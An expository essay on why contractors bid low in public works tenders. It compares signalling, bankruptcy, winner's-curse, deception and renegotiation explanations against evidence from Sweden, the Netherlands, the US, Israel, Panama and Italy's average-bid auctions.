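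The lower price hurts the penniless firm less. It could have gained 4 million by posing as the firm with 10 million, and under the pooled terms it gains 4.5 million. If bankruptcy itself costs the authority nothing, the authority pays, on average, the expected cost of the road plus the firms' profits. The floor has therefore made the road more expensive without any benefit.

Contractors' profits also rise under a LoLA, from 0.33 to 0.40 in the two-firm example. But in this case the authority gets a better road for its money, because the lottery sometimes replaces a bad builder with a good one.

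Lopomo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different assumptions about how a higher price affects a given firm. In the bankruptcy models, a higher price directly improves the firm's performance, because a firm with more money is more likely to finish the road. In their own model, a bad builder produces the same bad road at any price, so a price floor can help only by changing which firm wins.

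This holds even if the firm chooses how well to build after it has signed. In an extension of the model, a firm that saves nothing by skimping makes full effort, at a total cost of 1. The firm that saves the most makes half the effort and pays an expected fine of 0.25, for a total cost of 0.75, so it can bid lower but does worse work. Its effort depends on the savings and the fine but not on the price, because it keeps the same payment however well it builds. Bad work by low bidders therefore doesn't show which side is right. The two sides disagree about whether the same firm would have done better work for more money.

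The word "never" also goes beyond what Burguet and colleagues proved, because their argument covers only the case in which bankruptcy costs the authority nothing. When it costs something, they find examples in which pooling the poorest firms prevents more bankruptcies than pooling the richest. When it costs enough, the best rule is a fixed price and a draw among all the firms, much like the lottery in *Procurement Under Default Risk*. A fixed price is both a floor and a ceiling, and it is also the best rule in Manelli and Vincent's model when quality rises steeply enough with cost.

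## The view that low bids are honest mistakes

In the explanations so far, the contractor knows something the authority does not, such as its costs, its assets or the quality of its work. But a firm can bid too low because it has misjudged the job. If several firms estimate the cost of a road, some will underestimate it by chance, and the lowest bid will usually come from one of them. Economists call this the winner's curse.

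### The lowest of several honest forecasts

Suppose a road will cost 100 million euros whoever builds it. The firms don't know this, so each makes a forecast, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120 million. The forecasts are right on average, and each firm naively bids its forecast.

With n bidders, the forecasts divide the range from 80 to 120 into n + 1 gaps, which are equally wide on average. The lowest forecast is one gap above 80, so it averages 80 + 40/(n + 1).

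| Number of bidders | Average lowest bid | Average loss if the winner pays the overrun | Chance that the lowest bid is below cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 87.5% |
| 7 | 85 | 15 | 99.2% |
| 26 | 81.5 | 18.5 | almost 100% |

None of these firms has lied, and all are equally good builders. The winner bid low only because its forecast was wrong. In the terms of the 2013 road-tender game, a firm that wins at 85 is incapable, but it doesn't know that it can't build the road for 85, and its rivals couldn't have done so either.

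An experienced bidder estimates what the road is likely to cost if its own forecast turns out to be the lowest. That is 10 more than the forecast with three bidders and 15 more with seven. A firm that added only these amounts to its forecast would just break even. If the firms know nothing about the cost except that a forecast can be wrong by up to 20 either way, in equilibrium each adds 20, however many rivals it has.

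Suppose all the rivals add 20, so their bids fall between 100 and 140. A firm that adds only 15 will bid between 95 and 135. Compared with adding 20, it replaces bids between 135 and 140, which hardly ever win, with bids between 95 and 100, which always win and always lose money. A firm that adds 25 replaces bids between 100 and 105, which usually win at a small profit, with bids above 140, which never win. So no firm gains by adding more or less than 20. When every firm adds 20, the winner makes an average profit of 10 against two rivals and 5 against six.

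### Whether bidders correct for it

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) summarises a review of the evidence, most of which comes from sales, where the highest bid wins and bidders risk paying too much. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. In other auctions, groups of three or four bidders earned part of the profit that theory predicts, while groups of six or seven lost money.

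Bidders who only partly correct for the curse would produce that pattern. If every firm in the road example added 12 to its forecast instead of 20, the winner would make 2 on average with three bidders and lose 3 with seven.

The review's field example is Alaska's 1969 sale of leases on the North Slope. The winning bids totaled $900 million, and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The winners could therefore have won with much lower bids, but they didn't necessarily lose money, since some of the leases may have been worth the price.

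Construction firms bid far more often than students do, and a firm that keeps losing money on its contracts will learn or go bankrupt. Stoll (2021), in *Bid amount decision making for large integrated infrastructure projects*, interviewed six of the largest Dutch infrastructure contractors about how they set their prices. The contractors estimate the construction cost and add a mark-up for risk, overheads and profit. The mark-up could include a correction for the winner's curse, but managers choose it under time pressure, based on experience, personal belief and gut feeling. They don't use the formal bidding models that researchers have proposed since the 1950s. This leaves plenty of room for error, but it doesn't show that their mark-ups are too small.

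Once the authority has opened the bids, it knows more than any bidder did, because the average of seven naive bids is a much better guide to the cost than any one of them. A bid far below the rest therefore looks like a mistake. But comparing bids does not reveal an error that all the firms share. If every firm overlooks the wet ground and underestimates the cost by 10, the seven bids average 90 and the lowest averages 75.

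Honest mistakes also limit what penalties can achieve. Making contractors pay at least a fifth of any overrun stops incapable firms from bidding low only if they know they are incapable. Suppose that 60 of every 100 firms are capable, and that 20 of the other 40 wrongly believe they can build for the low price. Those 20 bid low along with the 60 capable firms, so a low bidder is capable with probability 0.75. A heavier penalty does not raise this probability, because none of the 20 expects to pay it. For the road worth 105, the authority earns 12 on average when contractors pay a fifth of overruns, compared with 15 if every firm knew its own type. A heavier penalty might still persuade firms to survey the ground more carefully.

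### The case for deception

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) reject honest mistakes as the main cause of cost overruns in transport projects. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, they compared the final construction costs of 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries with the forecasts available at the time of the decision to build, after adjusting for inflation. Their often-quoted findings are that 86% of projects had overruns and that the average overrun was 28%. The average was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

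Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest errors would fall on both sides of the true cost, and that forecasts would improve as forecasters gained experience. They found no improvement over 70 years. They also reject optimism as an explanation, since a whole profession seems unlikely to fool itself for decades. They therefore attribute low forecasts to self-interest, because a low forecast helps to get a project approved and the forecaster seldom suffers for it.

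Flyvbjerg and colleagues also cite interviews by Martin Wachs, in which American transit planners said they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. These interviews are the most direct evidence of lying, but they cover only a few projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they have not conclusively proved that lying is the main cause.

### Overruns from unbiased forecasts

The winner's curse undermines the argument that honest errors would cancel out. Suppose a ministry is considering 100 roads that would each cost 100 million euros. Its forecasts are again spread evenly between 80 and 120 million, and it builds every road with a forecast below 100 million. It therefore builds about 50 roads, with an average forecast of 90 million, and all of them overrun. The forecasts for the other 50 were too high, but nobody finds out because those roads are never built. If money is tighter and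 the ministry builds only the roads with forecasts below 90 million, the average forecast falls to 85 million and the average overrun rises from 10 million to 15 million.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove a general version of this. If a better forecast makes a project more likely to be chosen, the chosen projects will on average turn out worse than forecast, even if the forecasts for all the candidates were unbiased. This holds even when projects differ in their true value and politics or chance affects which ones go ahead. Stricter selection widens the average gap between forecast and outcome. But if better projects tend to get better forecasts, the chosen projects are still better on average than a random selection.

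To see how large the effect could be, they took the 461 road and rail projects that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors to create forecasts, and picked the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. Costs overran by about 15% on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by about 30% when it was 50%. Tougher competition also had a strong effect. With errors of 40% and only a tenth of the candidates chosen, the forecasts were almost 40% too low.

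Honest errors can produce an average overrun of 28%, but in the main simulation they have to be very large. The simulation cannot show how large real errors are, because Eliasson and Fosgerau chose the size. They say that they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and that there is substantial evidence of deception. Selection also explains the lack of improvement only if forecasts are still about as imprecise as they were, since smaller errors would have led to smaller overruns.

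Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, accept that if only projects that look good on paper go ahead, the record will show underestimated costs even when the estimates are "honest and balanced". They add that this is hard to correct for because unbuilt projects have no final cost. From a larger sample of 2,062 projects, they still conclude that the main problem is bias, not error. They argue that their figures probably understate the problem, since managers of failing projects often withhold their data. That may be true, but it doesn't distinguish biased forecasts from honest ones that were too low by chance and survived selection.

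Flyvbjerg's own explanation has also moved towards honest mistakes. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) gives self-deception and lying equal weight. It relies on the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a task to go well even when one knows that most similar tasks have run late or over budget. In one experiment, psychology students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they had predicted. A study of 44 chemical plants owned by firms such as 3M and Texaco found that construction cost more than twice the initial estimates. These firms had no taxpayers to mislead, though a manager who wants a plant may still mislead head office.

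By 2021, Flyvbjerg and Bester had told the head of a rail company that the cost overrun on a high-speed line came from optimism, unless someone had deliberately misrepresented the figures. Like the winner's curse, optimism doesn't require anyone to lie, but it differs in making the average cost forecast too low.

### When Swedish costs rise

*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) compared forecasts with final costs for all 276 national transport projects that Sweden completed between 2004 and 2022. Final costs were on average only 4% above the estimates on which the government gave final approval, and the median difference was 1%. The differences varied widely between projects, with a standard deviation of 22%.

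Most of the growth came earlier. In a partly overlapping set of projects, costs rose by almost 60% on average from when a project first appeared in the national plan to when it was ready for construction. A minority of projects with enormous increases pulled up this average, and in half of the projects costs rose by 20% or less. Eliasson adjusted all the figures with a construction cost index, which had risen faster than general inflation, so the increases in real terms were larger.

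The government can cancel a project at several points but rarely does so once the project is in the plan, so in practice what gets built depends on the early forecast. This fits the selection account well, since costs grow after that forecast, while the later estimate, which hardly affects the choice, is nearly right on average. But lying would produce the same pattern, because a project's supporters gain most from a false figure before the project enters the plan. Eliasson, who also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, argues that the agency has little reason to understate costs, though outside supporters do. He doubts that anyone can separate the causes, and thinks the remedy either way is to cancel projects when their costs rise too far.

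### Budgets are not bids

Both sides mostly compare final costs with the sponsoring public bodies' budgets. The road-tender game of Cantarelli and colleagues is about a contractor's price, which is usually set after the budget. The invented road that overran its winning bid but not its budget would count as a small underrun in Flyvbjerg's or Eliasson's data. A road with a 28% overrun in the same data could have cost exactly what the contractor bid.

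Flyvbjerg's figures therefore give little support to a theory of lowball bidding. The people with a motive to deceive at that stage are mainly local politicians and planners competing for national money.

Dutch evidence fits poorly with the signalling account. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues, 2013) found that costs overran mainly between the formal decision to build and the start of construction. During construction, most projects came in below the estimate. If contractors' false prices were the main cause of Dutch overruns, one would expect costs to rise after work began.

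The pattern is not universal. Eliasson cites an Italian study in which authorities tended to budget too much and the large overruns came during construction. He suggests that generous budgets may have allowed opportunism at that stage.

### The sea lock at IJmuiden

Contractors' prices can be compared directly in one Dutch tender, for the expansion of the sea lock at IJmuiden. According to press reports cited by Stoll, the winning bid was about 350 million euros and the next two were both about 450 million, all after discounting. Stoll remarks that a bid 10 million below the nearest rival would have been enough to win. The project later ran into setbacks and large cost overruns.

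Chance could produce such a gap. If three firms bid their honest forecasts, and each forecast can be wrong by up to 20% either way, the lowest bid will be at least 22% below the next one in about 6% of tenders. That is unusual, but Stoll picked this tender because it was unusual. Bidders on contracts like this also design what they build, so the winner may have had a cheaper design that proved harder to carry out.

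Whether the winner could have gained by lying depends on who pays for an overrun. Suppose the lock really costs 450 million and the winner has to pay the whole overrun. A firm that knows this and bids 350 million loses 100 million, so it would need some other gain at least that large from getting the job. It would also expect competent rivals to bid around 450 million, so it could probably win with a bid of 440 million and lose only 10 million. A firm therefore has no obvious reason to bid as low as 350 million unless it sincerely expects the lock to cost much less than 450 million.

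If the authority covers any shortfall, a false low bid costs the contractor nothing, and the 2013 game predicts that everyone will bid low. But the two rivals for the same job would hardly have bid 450 million if they had expected the authority to do so.

A firm might still knowingly bid below cost if it had few assets to lose or expected to win claims for extra payment. It might also accept a loss to keep its staff busy or to enter a market, and Stoll notes that contractors sometimes price jobs below their own estimates of construction cost to win them. If such a firm finishes the lock properly and pays the whole shortfall itself, it has not misled the authority about what the lock will cost the public. The price is a misrepresentation only if the firm expects someone else to cover the shortfall.

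## The view that low bids anticipate renegotiation

A contractor can expect the authority to cover a shortfall even under a fixed price, because the authority's bargaining position weakens once work begins. Before the award, the authority can choose among several firms. Changing contractors when the road is half built means a second tender, a long delay and a new firm working from someone else's foundations. If that would cost 15 million euros, the authority is better off paying its current contractor anything up to 15 million extra. Economists call it hold-up when one side uses the other's cost of walking away to get better terms. The contractor still needs an occasion to ask for more money, but wet ground or a gap in the drawings is enough.

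### A bid of 85 for a job that costs 100

Suppose a road costs 100 million whoever builds it, and every bidder expects to gain 15 million from later claims, beyond the cost of any extra work. A firm that won at 100 would make 15, so a rival bids 95 and still makes 10, and firms keep undercutting each other until one bids 85. The winner then collects 85 under the contract and 15 in claims, and makes no profit. The authority pays 100, the same as if renegotiation had been impossible.

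No firm can build this road for 85, but all of them offer to, so the authority can't infer from the low price whether the winner can deliver at that price. An authority that understands the game isn't deceived, because it adds 15 to every bid.

The bids can also still rank the firms by cost. If every firm bids 15 below its cost, the firm with the lowest cost, say 95, bids 80 and still wins.

When firms differ in their skill at claims, the lowest bidder may not be the firm with the lowest building cost. Suppose firm A can build a road for 100 and extract 15 through renegotiation, while firm B can build it for 95 and extract only 5. A can bid as low as 85 without making a loss, and B only as low as 90, so A wins with a bid just under 90 and ends up receiving nearly 105. Without renegotiation, B would have won at just under 100. The authority therefore pays about 5 more for a road that costs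 5 more to build.

Some evidence suggests that bidders think this way. In *Optimal Cost Overruns*, Herweg and Schwarz (2017) cite a laboratory experiment in which bidders who could gain more from renegotiation by threatening bankruptcy bid more aggressively. They also cite Atsushi Iimi, who concluded from a study of rural road contracts that firms expecting overruns would probably cut their bids significantly.

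### Bluffing after the award

A contractor can also threaten to sue rather than to walk off the site, as in the model that Pauwels and Kort (2006) built in *Renegotiating Government Procurement Contracts* to explain what they saw in Belgium. In 663 Flemish road contracts from 1990 to 1995, revised prices averaged 10% above the original ones. The standard error of 1.46% implies a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points, so individual contracts varied widely. Belgian law allows a new price after unforeseen events that do serious damage. Many officials believed that the events were often a pretext, and disputes rarely reached court.

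In the model, the contractor learns its cost only after signing. Suppose the road costs 90 if the work goes well and 110 if it goes badly, with equal probability, and the contract price is 85. Only the contractor knows which has happened. It proposes a new price. If the authority refuses, a court finds out the true cost and adds 20 to the contract price if the cost was high and nothing if it was low. The court case costs each side 8 if the road's cost was high and 2 if it was low.

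If the contractor asks for 100 whether its cost is high or low, refusing would cost the authority 87 half the time and 113 the other half. That averages 100, so the authority may as well pay. The contractor would get only 97 from the court if its cost was high and 83 if it was low, so it prefers to ask for 100 in both cases. It makes 10 when its cost is low and loses 10 when its cost is high. Since it breaks even on average, competition pushes the original bid down to 85, which is less than the road costs to build even in the low-cost case.

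This is another pooling equilibrium, but now the claim is the uninformative message. If the work goes badly only one time in five, the pooling breaks down. A contractor with low costs then asks for 2 extra, which the authority pays because fighting would cost as much. A contractor with high costs asks for 28 extra, and the authority takes 87% of those requests to court to deter low-cost contractors from bluffing. Bids rise to about 89.6. The authority pays 96.8 on average for a road with an expected cost of 94, and the difference goes on litigation.

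The scarcity of Flemish court cases fits the first equilibrium better. But the 10% doesn't show that firms were counting on the money when they bid. Part of it must have paid for real extra work, and only the amount above that work's cost can finance a low bid.

### When changes cost more than they bring in

Renegotiation can waste money even without litigation. Suppose that collecting 15 in claims costs the contractor 6 in managers' time and idle crews. Its net gain is then 9, so it bids 91 instead of 85. The authority's final bill is 106 instead of 100, because competition lowers the bid only by the contractor's net gain.

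Bajari and colleagues estimated adaptation costs on California paving contracts at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, much more than the firms' profit markups. Their method compares bids with later payments. If extra payments were pure gain, bidders should lower their bids by a dollar for each extra dollar they expect. In a 2007 draft covering 414 contracts, they found that bids instead rose by 96 cents for each dollar of extra work, and inferred that a dollar of extra work brought $1.96 in added costs.

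On these roads, the expectation of changes seems to have raised bids, which counts against the view that firms bid low because they expect changes. But jobs that need many changes may simply be harder in ways that the state's cost estimate misses. The draft reports that bids rose by more than seven dollars for each dollar that the state later deducted for late or faulty work, a figure that looks suspicious for this reason. Bajari and colleagues tried to address the problem by using the identity of the state engineer on each project, since some engineers are more generous with extra payments. They still found large costs.

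### Bidding on the engineer's mistakes

A contractor can also profit from expected changes without lowering its total bid. On many American road contracts, contractors bid a price per unit of each item. The state multiplies these prices by its own estimated quantities to find the lowest bid, but pays for the quantities actually used. Bajari and colleagues give an example with estimates of 25,000 tons of asphalt and 10,000 square yards of sidewalk. A contractor planned to charge $25 per ton for the asphalt and $9 per square yard for the sidewalk, for a total bid of $715,250 including a few rumble strips. It then notices that the job will need 5,000 more tons of asphalt and 3,000 fewer square yards of sidewalk than the state estimated. If it charges $26.60 and $5 instead, its total bid stays the same and its expected payment rises by $20,000.

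Bid skewing, in which contractors raise their unit prices on items they expect to overrun, was modest in the California data. A contractor expecting a 10% overrun on an item raised that item's price by about a quarter of 1%. The state can reject a badly unbalanced bid, and it can reopen the unit price if the quantity overruns by more than 25%.

Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Bidding and Contract Renegotiation*, found more evidence for this view in Vermont. They studied itemised bids on 312 projects from 2004 to 2009, and assumed that bidders judge the chance of a change from how often the state had changed each item in the past. Concrete, for instance, was renegotiated 30% of the time, and the removal of structures never was. Markups were 7–9% higher on items likely to change. Firms lowered their prices on other items to stay competitive, but still raised their margins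 on the whole project by 3–4%. On contracts with change orders, the average winning bid was 2.3% below the state's estimate and the average final payment was 5.6% above it.

If all bidders in a perfectly competitive market had spotted the same errors, they would have lowered their bids until the extra profit disappeared. Vermont averaged only 3.3 bidders per contract, so it isn't surprising that some of the profit remained. Jung and colleagues also found no detectable adaptation costs at the project level, which contradicts the California result. The two studies cover different states and measure different kinds of change, and they don't establish how much of a later payment a contractor keeps.

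A skewed bid can also have an innocent explanation. In *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*, Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2023) studied bridge maintenance in Massachusetts and found that firms put lower unit prices on items with more uncertain quantities, as a cautious firm would do to make its income more predictable. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2023), their study of 440 projects implies that a more predictable process could cut the price of a typical contract by 14.5%.

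### Overruns that save money

In the accounts so far, the authority loses from renegotiation or at best breaks even. Two theories suggest that it might invite renegotiation on purpose. In a 2007 model by Juan-José Ganuza, which Herweg and Schwarz summarise, contractors specialise in different designs and the authority doesn't yet know exactly what it needs. If it worked out that it wanted a steel bridge and said so, the steel specialist would have no close rival and could charge more. A vague design makes the firms closer competitors. The authority therefore spends too little on planning, gets lower bids, and pays for the changes later. Overruns in this model come from weak competition, because if the firms were interchangeable the authority would have no reason to skimp on the design.

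In Herweg and Schwarz's model, the authority knows what it wants but cannot commit to not renegotiating the contract. It chooses between a simple design and a fancy one, and costs vary more between firms for the fancy one.

| | Two-lane bridge | Three-lane bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the authority | 120 | 150 |
| Firm A's cost | 80 | 100 |
| Firm B's cost | 90 | 130 |

The third lane is worth 30. Adding it would cost A 20 and B 40, so it is worth building only if A gets the job. Assume that the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, and that the two parties to the contract split any gain from changing it equally.

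If the authority tenders the two-lane bridge, B bids 90. A expects to earn 5 by adding the lane later, so it bids 75, which is 5 below its cost. A wins, receives 90, and then negotiates another 25 for the third lane, for a total of 115. If the authority tenders three lanes from the start, B bids 125 because it expects to negotiate the design down to two lanes, and A wins at a price of 125. The two-lane tender costs the authority 10 less, even though it has an overrun of 28% and the three-lane tender has none.

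A's bid is below cost, but it correctly signals that A is the better builder, since the better builder has the most to gain from the upgrade and so bids lowest. Herweg and Schwarz prove that with two types of firm, the bids still separate them even if the authority never observes the winner's cost directly, and that no pooling equilibrium exists. This is nearly the opposite of the example in which everybody bids 85, because here the firms' later gains come from building efficiently.

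The saving depends on A having a weaker rival. If both bidders had A's costs, the two-lane tender would bring bids of 75 and the upgrade would add 25, for a total of 100, the same as a three-lane tender would cost. Any money wasted on changing the contract would then be a pure loss to the authority. Renegotiation can also fail and leave the authority with the wrong bridge. In Herweg and Schwarz's numerical example, with equal bargaining power and six bidders, the simple design is the better choice only if renegotiation fails at most 25% of the time. With twelve bidders, the limit is 10%.

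Herweg and Schwarz know of no direct evidence that authorities choose simple designs for this reason, and they don't argue that most severe overruns are efficient. Their examples still show why an overrun is poor evidence of a false bid. The Sydney Opera House cost 14.6 times its initial price, or 7.5 times after adjusting for inflation, but part of the extra money paid for a more complicated building, including the famous roof in place of a much flatter one.

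### The official in the middle

These models treat the authority as a single decision-maker that cares about every euro it spends. In practice, a project manager who isn't spending their own money decides whether to approve a claim. *Game Theory Framework for Mitigating the Cost Pendulum in Public Construction* (Giat and Mitelman, 2025) adds this manager as a third player. It starts from 148 projects at a large Israeli public body, where winning bids averaged 8% below the expert estimate and final payments averaged 16% above it.

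After the award, the contractor either keeps to the contract or exploits it, for example by making false claims. The manager is either strict or lenient. Giat and Mitelman use symbols for two of the quantities, so suppose that strictness saves the authority 6% of the road's cost and that fighting a strict manager costs an exploitative contractor another 4%. The table gives the contractor's gain or loss as a percentage of the true cost, followed by the manager's ranking of the outcome.

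| | Strict manager | Lenient manager |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor keeps to the contract | −8; best | −2; second |
| Contractor exploits it | +6; worst | +16; third |

The contractor does better by exploiting the contract whether the manager is strict or lenient. When the contractor does so, the manager prefers to be lenient, because nobody at the office will reward the manager for the fight that strictness brings. The result is the 16% overpayment, the worst of the four outcomes for the public.

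Giat and Mitelman consider two reforms. The authority could reward strict managers, or it could give the contract to the firm closest to the average bid, so that an honest winner no longer starts with a loss. The effect depends on how much a dispute costs the contractor. These are the public's losses, again as a percentage of the road's cost:

| Reform | Dispute costs 4% | Dispute costs 12% |
|---|---|---|
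| None | 16 | 16 |
| Average-bid award only | 16 | 0 or 16 |
| Rewards for strictness only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 0 |

Giat and Mitelman recommend using both strict managers and an average-bid award. But when disputes cost the contractor little, the average-bid award adds nothing to what strict managers achieve, and using it means giving up on finding the cheapest builder.

The Israeli figures also fit badly with the simple competitive model. If every bidder had expected a final payment 16% above the true cost, someone should have bid far more than 8% below that cost. Perhaps bidders were unsure that their claims would succeed. Or perhaps much of the extra payment was for extra work. The model treats the original estimate as the true cost, so in that case it overstates how much contractors were overpaid.

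There is little evidence on managers' motives. Giat and Mitelman asked senior project managers two questions through a social app. One answered that young managers sometimes play tough, then learn to approve claims because their superiors would overrule them anyway. Another wrote, "The contractor will not pay out-of-pocket under any scenario".

If that is right, contract penalties can deter much less than they appear to. In the 2013 game, an incapable firm stayed honest if it had to pay at least a fifth of a 50 million overrun. If managers enforce the clause only half the time, the share has to be at least two fifths. An authority may intend to hold firms to their prices and still attract low bids from firms that know its staff.

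Some officials favour a particular firm. In a model by Arozamena, Weinschelbaum and Ganuza (2023), a firm that expects better treatment in renegotiation bids lower and wins more often. The lowest bid may therefore come from the firm with the best connections. In the model, the sponsor also invests less in specifying the design when favouritism is stronger, since a vague contract leaves more to renegotiate.

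### The Panama Canal locks

In 2009 three consortia competed to design and build a third set of locks for the Panama Canal. Grupo Unidos por el Canal, led by the Spanish firm Sacyr, bid $3.12 billion. GlobeSt's *Panama Canal Authority Looks at Third Lock* (2009) gives the other bids as $4.19 billion and $5.98 billion. They came from teams led by Bechtel and by the Spanish group ACS, according to ENR's *Spain-Led Team Wins Plum Job in Panama Canal Expansion*.

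The winning bid was only 10% below the canal authority's own estimate of $3.48 billion. It looks like a lowball because it was about a quarter below its nearest rival, but the other two bids were 20% and 72% above the estimate. Four months earlier, KHL's *Three competing for US$ 2.73 billion Panama locks* (2009) had reported an expected cost below even the winning bid. Technical merit also counted for more of the score than price, 55% against 45%, as Construction Briefing's *Preferred bidder for US$ 3.12 billion Panama Canal locks* (2009) reported, and the winner had the highest combined total.

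The consortium could have bid a billion dollars more and still undercut Bechtel, so, as with the IJmuiden lock, the gap suggests that the winner misjudged either the job or the competition. But according to GlobeSt, the canal authority had also set its estimate as a maximum price and kept it secret from the bidders. A bidder worried about exceeding an unknown ceiling had reason to bid well below its rivals, and the winning bid was only $360 million under that ceiling.

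The consortium later claimed large extra payments, and the dispute went to international arbitration. Those claims are consistent with a plan to bid low and renegotiate, but a firm that had honestly underestimated the work would have pursued them just as hard. Internal calculations from before the bid would be better evidence of such a plan if they showed that the consortium was counting on income from claims.

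## How the evidence tells the explanations apart

Researchers almost never see the calculations a firm makes before it bids, so they have to compare explanations of low bids by how well each predicts prices, final bills and bankruptcies.

The explanations make different predictions because they differ on three points. The first is whether the bidder knows that its price is too low. An incapable firm in the 2013 road-tender game knows this, as does a firm that plans to recover the money through claims, but a firm that has misjudged the ground does not. The second is who pays when the cost exceeds the price. The third is what sets the lowest bidder apart from its rivals, which could be its ability, assets, quality of work, skill at claims or bad luck with a forecast.

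| Explanation | Overruns | Bankruptcies | Winner's profit | More bidders | More risk on the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimates reveal nothing (2013 game) | Whenever an incapable firm wins | None, since the authority pays | Same gain for capable and incapable firms | No change once every firm bids low | Incapable firms stop bidding low |
| Little to lose | When the work goes badly | Common among winners | Good if the work goes well, otherwise the firm fails | A weak firm is more likely to win | Solvent firms bid higher, so weak firms win more often |
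| Low quality | Not necessarily; defects appear later | No more than usual | Highest for the cheapest builders | Lower prices and worse roads | Little change unless the authority can prove defects |
| Honest mistakes | The firm's costs exceed its price | Only after very large losses | Lower than the firm expected, often a loss | Larger losses, unless firms correct for the winner's curse | The same firms bid low, perhaps after better surveys |
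| Renegotiation | Common, and bidders expect them | Rare | Ordinary, since claims make up for the low price | Firms give up more of the expected gain in their bids | Higher bids and fewer claims |

Authorities mostly record overruns, but nearly all the explanations predict overruns of some kind, so these records do little to tell them apart. Profits would be better evidence, though few firms publish them job by job. A firm that bids 85 for a road that costs 100 loses money if it made a mistake and has to pay for it, but breaks even if it correctly planned on 15 in claims. A change in the rules can also help distinguish the explanations, and two Italian authorities changed theirs in 2003.

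### Italy's average-bid auctions

Under Italy's 1994 procurement reform, public works contracts went to the lowest bidder. Unreliable contractors kept winning with very low bids, so the government first demanded larger deposits from firms that offered unusually deep discounts. By 1998 it had adopted an average-bid auction, which awards the contract to a firm whose bid is near the average instead of the lowest bidder. (Giat and Mitelman recommend a similar rule for Israel.) Decarolis (2014), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening*, studied what happened when two authorities went back to awarding contracts to the lowest bidder. A 2013 draft of the paper gives the details.

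In Italy, firms bid by offering a percentage discount on the reserve price. Suppose ten firms offer discounts of 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 24 and 35%. The authority sets aside the top and bottom tenth of the offers, here 35 and 10, and averages the rest, which gives 17. It then averages the remaining offers above 17 (18, 20 and 24), which gives 20.7. The highest discount below that figure wins, so the firm that offered 20% gets the contract. The firm that offered 35% would have won under lowest-price award, but under this rule the highest discount always loses.

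To win, a firm has to guess what the other firms will guess. Decarolis (2018), in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions*, proves that in the only equilibrium every firm offers no discount and chance picks the winner. A firm that offers more when everyone else offers zero is eliminated with the top tenth of discounts. If everyone else offers 10%, a firm that offers nothing is certain to win at the highest price. Actual discounts were above zero, but they clustered around a figure that each authority's regular bidders knew from past auctions, which was about 18% in Turin.

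In such an auction, the authority can therefore learn almost nothing about a firm's costs from its bid. It pays a high price and hires a nearly random firm, which at least keeps it from always hiring the most reckless one.

### Turin goes back to the lowest price

Until a national reform in July 2006, Italian law required the average-bid rule for contracts below about 5 million euros. In January 2003, after a bid-rigging case came to light, the Municipality of Turin dropped the rule and began awarding all its contracts to the lowest bidder. The County of Turin did the same two months later. The central government challenged both decisions in court, which kept other authorities from following until the reform.

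Decarolis compared simple public works in five northern regions. Most were road jobs, and all had reserve prices between 300,000 and 5 million euros. Engineers there calculate reserve prices from official price lists, so a 20% discount is roughly comparable across authorities.

To separate the effect of the new rule from everything else that changed in those years, Decarolis subtracted the change at authorities that kept the average-bid rule, a method called difference-in-differences. The Municipality's average winning discount rose from 17.1% before 2003 to 31.0% afterwards, while at the other authorities it fell from 12.8% to 12.4%. The difference between the two changes is about 14 points. Decarolis then adjusted for the type and size of the contracts and for lasting differences between authorities.

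Turin had chosen to abandon the average-bid rule, so Decarolis needed to compare it with authorities that would have done the same if the law had allowed it. When the law later allowed it, 26 authorities in the data abandoned the rule and 157 kept it. Those that abandoned it had larger populations and ran more auctions. The comparison groups are therefore authorities close to Turin in population, in number of auctions, or in both. The ranges below cover all three groups.

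| Effect of switching to lowest-price award | Municipality | County |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount (% of reserve price) | +12 to +14 | +8 to +9 |
| Overrun (% of reserve price) | +4 to +7 | 0 to +2, not significant |
| Delay (% of contract time) | +19 to +39 | +8 to +13, not significant |
| Days from opening the bids to award | +24 to +34 | +35 to +59 |

Decarolis summarises the Municipality's results as a 13% larger discount, 6% more in overruns and 28% more delay. On a job with a reserve price of 1 million euros, the Municipality would sign for 130,000 euros less but pay 60,000 more in overruns, for a net saving of 70,000. A 100-day job would finish 28 days later than under the old rule. According to the published abstract, half or more of the saving is lost to renegotiation. The draft's estimates range from 35% to 53%, so "half or more" is at the high end.

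The estimated rise in the discount stayed about the same size in most of Decarolis's checks, but the estimated harm to performance did not. When Decarolis allowed each authority its own time trend, the rise in the Municipality's discount halved to 6%, and the effects on overruns and delays became indistinguishable from zero. Errors in recording costs and completion dates could hide a real effect on performance. Still, the evidence that the new rule cut prices is much stronger than the evidence that it made performance worse.

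### What checking bids buys

Under lowest-price award, the authority's engineers check the lowest bid first. If it seems implausibly low, they ask the firm to justify its price, and they can reject the bid and move on to the next one. They rejected the lowest bid in about 10% of such auctions in the Italian data. Decarolis could not observe how thoroughly each authority checked bids, so used the number of days between opening the bids and awarding the contract as a proxy.

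By that measure the County checked more than the Municipality did. It got a smaller discount and suffered less harm, as one would expect if careful checks keep out reckless firms and lead the others to bid more cautiously. But a comparison of two authorities is weak evidence, and these two differ in other ways. The Municipality raises most of its own money in taxes, while the County depends more on transfers from the state and is less able to pay claims. Road maintenance is also one of the County's few core tasks, so it has more reason to resist a contractor that asks for more money or time.

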